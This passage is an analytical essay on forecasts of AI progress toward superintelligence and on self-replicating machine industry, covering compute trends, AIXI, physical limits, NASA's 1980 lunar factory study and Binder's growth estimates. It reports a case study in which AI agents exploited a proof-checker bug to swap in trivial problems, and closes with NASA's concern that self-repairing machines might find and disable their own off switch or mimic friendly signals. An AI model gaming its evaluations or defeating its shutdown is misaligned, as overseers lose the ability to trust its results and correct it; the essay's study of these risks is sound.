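Growth in spending is the factor least likely to last. Epoch AI puts yearly capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion. Five more years of 2.5-fold annual growth would take it to about $98 trillion, most of the world economy's current annual output. Growth could continue that long only if AI made the economy far larger, which forecasters of AI's power should not assume. A single company can grow faster than the total by taking a larger share of the world's chips. But Epoch AI thinks the leading developers together already use somewhat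 under half of all AI computing power, so as a group they could gain little more than one doubling this way.

Genewein and colleagues address the objection by considering a slower case, in which spending does not grow and the computing cost of a fixed task falls by a factor of four each year. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They call the result "Cognitive Industrialization", in which machines do today's cognitive work so cheaply that it becomes a commodity, even if no machine ever becomes smarter than today's best.

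This is the most persuasive part of the extrapolation because it needs no new abilities, though it does need new algorithms. Hardware that improves 1.5-fold a year cuts the cost only 58-fold over ten years. The rest of the millionfold reduction, a factor of about 18,000, has to come from software that nobody has written yet.

### Checking the three factors

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a slightly lower hardware estimate of 1.3-fold a year, which reduces the ten-year total from 32 billion to about 8 billion. Hardware and spending together imply that the computing power used for the largest training runs grows nearly fourfold a year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth at about fivefold. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about algorithms.

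Nobody can count algorithmic progress as they count chips, so researchers have to infer it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. This is the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *C* is a model's ability, *F* is the computing power used to train it, *k* is how much extra computing power helps, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes that shared the same training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computing power needed for a given level of ability therefore fell each year by a factor of

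e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

This is twice the DeepMind figure, which would make the tenfold estimate conservative. But Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The three families gave central estimates of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty ran from 1 to 50. Using that range in the DeepMind calculation gives ten-year growth by a factor of between 550,000 and 5 × 10²². The study is also not a fully independent check on the report, since Google DeepMind paid for the study and Samuel Albanie is an author of both.

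Newer evidence comes from Anthropic, a competitor. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He did so in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in response to similar disclosures from OpenAI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms. Kaplan's claim covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that the largest ones may well have used more.

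If Anthropic needed less computing power than outsiders thought, its algorithms must have contributed more. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 45 percent of the yearly growth in the DeepMind calculation and 54 percent of the growth in ability that Ho and colleagues measured. The forum essay *My picture of the present in AI* suggests 60 to 80 percent. The total could therefore be about right even if the three factors are wrong. But a larger contribution from algorithms would make the total harder to forecast, because analysts can watch factories, power stations and budgets for signs that growth in computing power is about to slow, but have no comparable signs for algorithmic progress.

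### From computing power to ability

Knowing the exact figure for effective compute would still not settle how capable the machines will be. In the formula above, ability rises with the logarithm of computing power, so ten-billionfold growth over the decade adds 0.168 × ln(10¹⁰), or about 3.9 units. That is about seven times the gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, which was 0.56 units. Ten-millionfold growth adds about five times that gain. The thousandfold disagreement about computing power therefore becomes a difference in ability of about two such gains.

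The same gain looks much larger when expressed as a time horizon. Ho and colleagues also matched their scores to METR's time horizons and found that each step multiplies the horizon by about eight. GPT-5's horizon was around three hours, so seven steps would raise it to about 2,400 working years. That figure isn't credible, because it is extrapolated from models whose horizons were measured in hours at most. But it shows why Genewein and colleagues say that ability might grow linearly, exponentially or anything in between. Steady progress in the scores corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, and neither scale measures whether a machine could run a research field.

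Scaling laws are better at predicting pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This loss has followed the most regular trend in AI, but it does not determine ability either. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists the figures Kaplan compared for four OpenAI models. A lower loss is better, and the ability score is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

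| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but is less capable than o1 and o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Pretraining loss does not measure the effect of that stage.

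The loss trend can also change. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models and found that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it had from 2022 to 2025. Ho and colleagues report a similar but smaller surprise in their ability trend. Someone who extended that trend from September 2024 would have underestimated the following year's progress, because models that reason step by step were about to appear.

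AI performance is also getting harder to measure. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a programmer 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest problems, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. AI ability in 2036 is hard to forecast when current ability is this uncertain.

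### The best possible agent

An upper bound would help because it would hold however the trends turned out. Genewein and colleagues take theirs from AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter, one of the report's authors, devised in the early 2000s. AIXI acts in an unknown environment. After each action, it receives an observation and a reward, and it aims to collect as much reward as possible over time.

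It chooses each action roughly as follows:

1. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards.
2. It gives shorter programs more weight, and drops those that its observations contradict.
3. It works out how much reward each possible plan would earn on average under the programs that remain.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, then starts again with the new observation.

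Suppose AIXI has received 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. A program that repeats "01" forever is very short, while one that prints those six digits and then switches to something else is longer. AIXI therefore expects a 0 next, but doesn't rule out a different digit. It experiments when it expects to learn something that will increase its later reward, and stops when it doesn't.

Legg and Hutter turned this into a measure of intelligence. The score of an agent π is

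Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ, *V* is the reward the agent can expect to collect there, and *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to run every program to see what it produces, and some programs never finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of these in advance, so a real machine would get stuck on the first step. Programmers have written approximations that consider only some programs or only short plans, and these improve with more computing power. But the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each small gain, and nobody builds leading AI systems with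 any of these approximations.

The value of such a bound depends on how close a real machine can get to it. For example, a heat engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half of its heat into work, so an engineer whose engine converts 40 percent knows how much improvement is possible. AIXI does not provide a similar measure, because it gives the best average score for an agent with unlimited computing power, and nobody can calculate the best score for an agent with a million chips. The theory shows that intelligence, defined in this way, has no natural stopping point at the human level, but not how far above that level anyone could get in practice.

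The average also covers every computable world, nearly all of them unlike ours. A specialised program may therefore beat AIXI in a particular world or at a given task. The choice of programming language affects the score, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Mathematicians often ignore this, since translating between languages adds only a fixed length to a program, but Genewein and colleagues concede that it may matter in practice. AIXI cannot represent itself as part of the world, because its hypotheses include only computable things and it is not computable. In 2025, researchers proposed a version that addresses this.

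The theory is more useful as a guide to what an intelligent system needs. AIXI combines a predictor, which estimates what is likely to happen, with a planner, which chooses what to do. Training a language model to predict text approximates the predictor. On this basis, Genewein and colleagues suggest that today's methods might reach superintelligence without meeting a theoretical barrier, though they call the argument neither complete nor conclusive. Kaplan's comparison fits this division, since GPT-4.5 is the better predictor but o3 had more practice at using its predictions.

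### What no machine could do

Other limits apply to any machine, whatever its design. The examples are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Source of the limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Physics | A signal takes at least 0.067 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth |
| Real time | A study of five-year survival takes five years |
| Making things | A factory takes time, energy and materials to build |
| Observation | If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, instruments a thousand times as precise add only 20 days |
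| Complexity | No computer can search every possible game of chess |
| Logic | No program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop |

Some of these limits become tighter as machines get faster. For a mind that ran a million times as fast as a person's, like the prisoner Vinge imagined, the 0.067-second delay would be like a wait of more than 18 hours. A superintelligence spread over the planet would therefore have to work more like a company whose offices exchange letters than like one very fast mind.

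Other limits are too remote to matter soon. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Today's chips use thousands of times as much.

Genewein and colleagues admit that none of this settles whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate of 1750. One reason is that limits from complexity usually concern perfect solutions to the worst cases, and a good approximation is often enough, as in Go. Showing that a feat is impossible in practice would also require proving that no good approximation exists, and such proofs are rare.

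They go further and argue that there may be no general way to tell beforehand how good an approximation can be. In data compression, for example, anyone can shorten a file by discarding detail, but no general method can calculate in advance how much quality the best short version will keep. One has to run the candidate programs to find out. Prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent, so some questions about what a superintelligence could predict have the same problem. This resembles Popper's argument that nobody can state a discovery before making it.

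Drexler used physical law to argue that certain machines would work. Here it only rules things out, and it rules out little that people hoped for. The limits in the table leave open whether an old body can be repaired. They are more informative about speed. Even if a machine designed a treatment tomorrow, showing directly that it lets 60-year-olds live to 150 would take ninety years. Researchers could look for earlier signs, but they would first have to find out which ones are reliable.

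### Four routes and what could block them

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways AI could get from AGI to ASI, several of which could happen at once.

| Route | Main uncertainty | Chief frictions |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power, larger models and more data | How much ability extra scale will buy | Data, money, chips and energy run short |
| New kinds of algorithm | What they will be, and when anyone will find them | Ideas get harder to find, and may prove themselves only at great expense |
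| Large groups of AGI systems | Which tasks a group does better than its members | Coordination, and enough chips to run everyone |
| Recursive improvement | Whether it accelerates or fizzles out | Experiments take time, and tests of ability wear out |

Only the first has a long enough record to fit a forecasting model to. It also has the best-known obstacle, which is that developers may run out of good human-written text before 2030. Models can write their own training text, but training repeatedly on unfiltered output makes them worse. A possible way around this is the method used by AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. It could learn this way because the rules always determined who had won. The method is harder to apply in much of history or management, where no such rules determine whether an answer is right.

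The most original part of the argument concerns groups of AI systems. Even if individual systems stayed at human level, growing computing power could make it possible to run millions of them, and unlike people, they could copy what one had learned to all the others. Genewein and colleagues think large enough groups would probably become superhuman, at least in how much they could do.

How far copying an AGI can go toward superintelligence depends on the task. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who chose their moves by vote, even though the team played far better than most of its members could have alone. The report's definitions create a similar gap, because its AGI matches the median person while its ASI must outperform tens of thousands of experts. A million median people could check a great many documents, but it is much less clear that they could have produced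 general relativity. The first AGI would start from a better position than those people, since it would already be superhuman at many things, but copying it would not add abilities it lacked.

That worry becomes more serious if AI cannot form new concepts. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author, calls this possibility the "abstraction barrier". He suggests that systems trained on human writing may recombine human ideas without ever drawing new ones from raw data. The report gives the example of a modern model whose training text contains only science from before Newton. Such a model seems very unlikely to arrive at quantum mechanics. The example is suggestive, but no person of that time could have done so either, and the physicists who eventually did had two more centuries of experiments. A fairer test, proposed by Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, is whether an AI system with the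 information Einstein had could find general relativity. In 2025 he thought the answer was clearly no.

The report also answers Thorstad's objection that ideas get harder to find. The chip industry took more than four decades to increase its research effort 18-fold. Genewein and colleagues reply that if effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would allow 18 times as many artificial researchers, at the same cost, in little more than a year. But the tenfold figure includes growth in spending, as they partly concede. Without that, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and the same increase takes nearly two years. This is still very fast, so Thorstad's objection fails even after the correction. A better reply for him is that artificial researchers need chips to run their experiments as well as to run themselves.

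Their "evaluation problem" may prove harder to solve. Developers improve a system by scoring it, and a system under strong pressure to raise its score may exploit faults in the scoring. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others did the same. Some agents then objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. The researchers could see what had happened because they understood the problems. Once machines work beyond what people can check, it might be unclear whether a rising score reflects better mathematics or cheating, and recursive improvement could continue in the wrong direction for some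 time.

Governments or companies may also slow AI down deliberately, after an accident or because of public anger. The report gives competition between countries as the main force against such a slowdown. It does not predict which will have the stronger effect, and that cannot be worked out from growth rates.

### How much the report commits itself

*A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, welcomed the report and noted that its authors concede the future is unpredictable. They repeat this so often that many of their conclusions are hard to dispute. They write that an intelligence explosion "cannot be ruled out" and that ASI within the next decade or two "cannot easily be dismissed". No observation could refute either statement, and they give no probability for either outcome.

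The report makes one bolder claim, with low confidence, that AI is more likely to level off before AGI, or to pass through AGI to a weak form of ASI fairly smoothly, than to stop at the human level. Several obstacles would have to be insurmountable at once for AI to stop there, because even if single systems could get no further, groups of them still might. The claim could turn out to be wrong, but people might not agree that it had. AI systems are already far above the human level at some tasks and below it at others, so there may be no moment at which everyone accepts that AI has reached that level and stayed there.

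The step about groups is easier to test, and testing it doesn't require AGI. The report calls for "multi-agent scaling laws", which would measure how much better a group performs as it grows. Researchers can give the same problem to one copy of a current model, then to ten, a hundred and a thousand, and repeat this for different kinds of problem. If the gains usually faded after the first few dozen copies, running millions of them would seem a much less likely route to superintelligence.

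## Self-sustaining machine industry: NASA's 1980 study and the 2025 industrial explosion argument

To sustain themselves without people, machines that design better machines, as in Good's argument, would also need mines, smelters, chip factories and power stations, along with machines to repair and replace all of them.

### A machine that copies itself

John von Neumann, whose use of the word "singularity" Vinge later took up, was the first to work seriously on machines that reproduce. Sceptics argued that such a machine could not exist, because to copy itself it would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on for ever.

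Von Neumann avoided the regress by having the machine use its description first as instructions to follow and then as data to copy. He imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts, carrying a tape of instructions. The machine picks up parts one at a time, throws back any the tape doesn't call for, and joins the right ones into a second body. Then it copies the tape without interpreting it, puts the copy in the new machine and switches it on. Because the machine copies the tape, the tape only has to describe the body. Living cells do something similar with DNA, which they read to make proteins and copy when they divide.

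He later worked out a more abstract version, on a grid of squares each in one of 29 states, and proved that it could reproduce. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of these machines, he also showed that changes to the tape could produce offspring capable of more complex tasks than their parents. This answers another common objection, that a machine can only make something simpler than itself.

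The proof shows that the idea contains no contradiction, but it leaves out most of the engineering. The machine in the sea of parts is given finished components, and making those components is most of what a real industry does.

### The lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a team working for NASA spent ten weeks at the University of Santa Clara in California designing a factory that would mine the Moon and build more of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), describes the design. A 100-tonne "seed" would land and unpack itself. Robots would level the ground, melt lunar soil into a floor of basalt slabs and put up a canopy of solar cells. Other robots would dig soil, a chemical plant would separate it into useful materials, and workshops would turn these into parts and then machines. After a year, the seed would be a disc 120 metres across.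 From then on it would make 100 tonnes of its own components a year, enough for a second seed.

The team chose a mass of 100 tonnes and a replication time of one year before making detailed estimates. They picked 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have carried very roughly that much, and partly because some of the chemical equipment would not work well if it were much smaller. One year was a trial value. They then estimated the mass and power of each subsystem and got totals of 63 to 146 tonnes and 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. Those ranges are compatible with the chosen figures, but the upper power estimate is 24 times the lower one. The team called the numbers crude and the design a proof of principle.

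A 100-tonne seed that doubles every year reaches 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 tonnes after ten doublings. In the study's table, this happens in the eleventh working year because the first is spent unpacking. Each working year in the table takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle through the two-week lunar night, so the process would take 22 calendar years. The study also claims that output could reach about a million tonnes a year within ten years, but this counts working years and assumes that all existing machines help to build each new one.

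### Closure

The most useful idea in the study is closure, the share of its own needs that a system can supply. A factory has complete closure if it can make every part it contains (matter), power all its own work (energy) and control everything without outside help (information). Earlier studies of manufacturing in space concluded that a factory could supply 90 to 96 percent of its materials. The team called the rest "vitamin parts", such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but are hard to make. The earlier studies dealt with factories that made other products, so the percentages may be too high for a factory that has to copy itself.

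With a gap of 4 percent, the lunar factory's imports would grow as fast as the factory itself. It would need 4 tonnes of imports in its first year of growth. In the tenth, it would add 51,200 tonnes and need about 2,050 tonnes of imports, equivalent to some 80 Apollo missions in a single year.

But if Earth can send only 100 tonnes a year, the factory can add at most 100 ÷ 0.04 = 2,500 tonnes a year. It reaches that limit in the sixth year and grows by the same amount every year from then on, so after ten years it weighs 15,700 tonnes instead of 102,400. Any fixed limit on an essential import eventually turns exponential growth into linear growth.

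Closing the last few percent is expensive. For each chemical element, the team calculated

*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*),

where *O* is the element's share of the finished factory, *I* is its share of lunar soil and *E* is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers. *R* is the number of kilograms of soil the robots must dig for each kilogram of factory. Copper makes up about 14 parts per million of the soil and the team assumed 93 percent recovery, so a factory that was 1 percent copper would need about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram. Aluminium makes up 6.8 percent of the soil, so if the designers used it for the wiring instead, they would need less than a fifth of a kilogram.

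A factory needed 2 to 14 kilograms of soil for 90 percent closure, depending on its design. Complete closure took 45 kilograms for a factory that used only 18 elements and nearly 3,000 kilograms for one that used the 84 elements in the American economy. Designers can therefore improve closure a great deal by avoiding rare materials.

Having the right elements does not guarantee being able to make the parts. Each machine that fills a gap contains parts of its own, which may need further machines. If a design starts with *n* kinds of part, and each kind requires *m* new kinds on average, the total is

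*n* + *nm* + *nm*² + … = *n* / (1 − *m*).

With *m* = 0.9 the list becomes ten times as long, and with *m* = 0.99 a hundred times as long. If *m* is 1 or more, it never ends. The world economy shows that the list does end, since it makes all its own machines, although with the labor of billions of people. But Freitas and Zachary (1981), in a paper based on the same study, wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown". That size matters because an AI system that needed most of the world's industry to maintain itself would have far more points of failure than one that needed a single large factory.

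Later designers tried to avoid the problem by starting with an incomplete factory. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes landing as little as 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. Operators would control the equipment remotely at first, and it would gradually become able to make more of its own parts. The resulting industry might weigh from 156 to 40,000 tonnes. *Are self replicating machines feasible* still treats nearly complete closure as the most critical issue.

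Nobody has built a factory that reproduces itself. Freitas and Zachary mentioned a Japanese factory, then about to open, where 100 people would supervise robots making other robots. Robots have helped make robots ever since, but this has not led to runaway growth because people still run most of the mines, suppliers and power stations that such a factory depends on.

### Robots that build robot factories

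In *The Industrial Explosion*, published through the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) ask what would happen on Earth if AI could do all the thinking that industry needs. They describe a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect this loop to start later and run more slowly than recursive improvement in software, because a company can copy a program almost at once but would need years to make a million robots.

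The 2025 industrial explosion argument has three stages. In the first, AI watches human workers through cameras and tells each one what to do next. The paper's guess is that this would raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from better individual work, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. Those factors probably overlap, because the best firms also tend to employ the best workers. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and can build more robots without human labor. The third stage is the kind of nanotechnology Drexler described, which could be faster still because small things can generally copy themselves faster than large ones.

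For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, although they write "a few years" in one passage of their appendix. The calculation they trust more uses American manufacturing, which in 2022 added about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years (5.4 ÷ 2.6). They shorten this to a year because robots can work at night and AI might manage the factories better.

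Their other calculation starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Building new factories for the robots, and building them quickly, would add to the cost, which again brings the estimate to around a year.

Growth would then speed up as robots got cheaper. Judging by other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If that takes three doublings, each doubling takes 2^(−1/3), or 0.79, times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes one year, infinitely many would take 4.8 years in total. The total rises to 7.7 years if the growth rate doubles only after every five doublings. Like the similar software model, the formula must fail before then, because the Earth is finite.

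Davidson and Hadshar take their speed limit from biology. They think robots might eventually double in number in days or weeks, because fruit flies can do so within days and rats in about six weeks. This comparison is weak because flies and rats eat food in which other organisms have already assembled the complicated molecules, including the vitamins, so they live in something like von Neumann's sea of parts. Davidson and Hadshar also extend the cost trend to a billion times today's number of humanoid robots. They get a doubling time of a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the trend they choose. No factory could double in under a second, which suggests that such trends cannot hold over a billionfold increase.

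### Growth rates from government accounts

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, found a better source of evidence. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), he uses the tables for 2017, the latest detailed set, to ask how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. Von Neumann had worked out the mathematics for this too. The fastest growth rate *g* satisfies

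*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*,

where *x* lists the output of every industry. *A* gives the materials and energy each industry uses up, *D* the equipment it has to replace, and *B* the stock of buildings and machines it needs for each dollar of yearly output. Whatever is left after materials and replacements goes into growth.

Suppose an economy has a single industry, in which each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of materials and 5 cents of replacements, and requires 75 cents' worth of machines. That leaves 45 cents for new machines, so *g* = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.6 a year, and the economy doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.6 years, or about 14 months. Real economies grow far more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and because there would be nobody to work in the extra factories.

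Binder gives the details in a series of posts that starts with *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*.

| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2017 production methods, with robots as the workers and all output reinvested | 9 to 14 months |
| The same, with people consuming part of the output | 14 to 26 months |
| The best present or past method for each product, all output reinvested | 4 to 8 months |
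| The energy system alone, with solar panels designed for fast copying | 10 days to a month |

The third row comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with expensive machines. If robots made labour cheap again, methods from 1947 that used more labour and less machinery would often allow faster growth. Offices, canteens and drivers' cabs would also become unnecessary.

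These rates apply to an economy that is already mostly heavy industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* notes that the American economy now makes too many consumer goods and too few machines and raw metals to switch at once. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

The tables are much better evidence than fruit flies because they describe factories that exist, but they aren't evidence that machines will ever be able to do all the work. Binder assumes they will, and says in Part 1 that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect forecasting that full automation won't happen. By his own account, AI systems in August 2026 were not close to AGI, and robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Anyone who quotes the yearly doubling without stating that it depends on full automation makes the mistake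 Nordmann called foreshortening the conditional.

### Chips, ores and laws

Readers of Part 1 objected that chip production might be very hard to double every year. The most advanced chips require lithography machines, nearly all of which come from ASML in the Netherlands, and each machine contains parts from many specialised suppliers. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the physical capital an automated economy needs. Even if robots and the computing to run them cost ten times as much as he assumes, the economy would double in a little over two years. But he admitted that he had not looked at chips in detail, and that there might be a bottleneck within a larger category in the tables.

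His reply shows that chips would be affordable, but not that anyone could make enough of them. Running out of a product can stop all production even if it accounts for only 1 percent of costs. Chips were also a small part of the lunar factory, and NASA listed them among the vitamin parts.

Some jobs may also resist automation. Binder answers that if people still have to do one task in twenty, workers replaced by robots elsewhere can move to that task, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. This works for jobs that people can learn quickly, but less well for those that take longer to learn, such as repairing lithography machines.

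Construction takes time as well, and this matters more the faster the economy grows. If new machines take a time *τ* to come into use, the growth rate becomes

*g* = *k* e^(−*gτ*),

where *k* is the rate without any delay. With *k* = 0.8 a year and a delay of one year, the doubling time is 17 months instead of 10. Making the machines twice as productive would halve the doubling time if there were no delay, but here it only reduces it to 11 months.

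Raw materials seem less likely to stop growth early on. Davidson and Hadshar point out that past predictions of fatal shortages have usually been wrong, because people found substitutes. Mining is only about 1 percent of output in Binder's tables, so it could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Oil is an exception, because building up the machinery for an economy four times today's size would use up most of what remains, and switching to solar or nuclear power at present costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. Copper could also be a problem. Miners now dig ore that is about 0.5 percent copper, and an economy ten times larger would push them towards 0.15 percent. Below about 0.1 percent, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock and may take a hundred to a thousand times as much energy to extract. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, as it did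 in the lunar example.

Governments could ban a self-sustaining machine industry, and consumers might not want that many goods. One reader asked who would be "buying a car every other day". Binder answers both objections by pointing to competition between countries. He argues that a country that reinvested its output in more factories would soon outproduce its rivals, including in weapons, and that if one government banned the robots, another would allow them. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, also presents restraint as unstable for this reason.

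The argument is serious, but incomplete closure weakens it. A small country that welcomed the robots would still have to import advanced chips and the machines that make them, and the few countries that supply these could refuse to sell. Binder treats chips and regulation as separate objections, but they are stronger together because governments can enforce rules at a production bottleneck.

### What anyone can estimate beforehand

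Energy is the easiest part of such a system to estimate. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that a solar-powered factory's doubling speed is limited by how long its panels take to generate the energy used to make them. If that time is *P*, the growth rate cannot exceed 1/*P*, so the doubling time is at least 0.69 × *P*. Today's panels take about a year, so the minimum is roughly eight months.

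*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates how much better designs could reduce this. Panels that only had to last one year could be much thinner. With storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, a system of these panels could generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. Accounting for the factories that make the panels and for delays in building and transport, the paper puts the minimum doubling time at between ten days and a month.

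This estimate relies on physics, so it doesn't require knowing who designs the panels. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. Geologists' surveys provide similar limits for materials. This solar design would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, roughly five times the power the world uses now, although seawater contains more iodine and other designs might not need caesium.

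These limits only rule out faster growth. Part 4 leaves robots and chips out of the calculation because their long supply chains are much harder to work out from first principles. Even if solar power has a minimum doubling time of two weeks, the economy could still take two years to double because of its chip factories.

Goals are far harder to estimate because no law of nature limits them. Two systems with identical factories and power stations could use them for different purposes. The NASA team concluded that nobody could absolutely guarantee the good behaviour of an intelligent machine that can reproduce. They considered wiring its rules permanently into the hardware, but a machine that can repair itself can probably rewire itself.

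The team also worried that the machines' behaviour would drift. Suppose each factory uses half its capacity to make useful products and half to copy itself, so that the population grows by 50 percent a year. If one factory in a thousand has a fault that makes it use all its capacity for copying, and its copies inherit the fault, its descendants double every year and match the rest in number after 24 years. Natural selection could favour machines that help their own kind, and even machines that imitate friendly signals to get repairs they would not otherwise get.

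This prediction about what might spread depends on faults that pass from one generation to the next. Engineers could prevent most accidental faults, since a computer can check a copied program against the original, bit by bit. They would have more trouble with deliberate changes. An intelligent system would redesign its factories as it learned, and its organisation a century later would depend on discoveries nobody has made yet. Vinge's doubts about foreseeing the choices of superior minds apply here too.

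Long-term stability is hard to estimate because it depends on small differences in the yearly risk of fatal breakdown. A system with a 1 percent risk each year has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century, while one with a 0.1 percent risk has a 90 percent chance. Telling the two apart by observation would take hundreds of years of operation. Engineers can test pumps and chips separately, but those tests would not reveal a fault shared by every copy of the controlling software.

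The NASA team asked what a machine would need to find and disable its own off switch, and listed four abilities: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs and rebuilding its own hardware. They thought a machine that lacked any one of these probably could not do it, but they did not know whether all four would be enough. A factory that had to maintain itself for decades without people would probably need all four just to carry out repairs.
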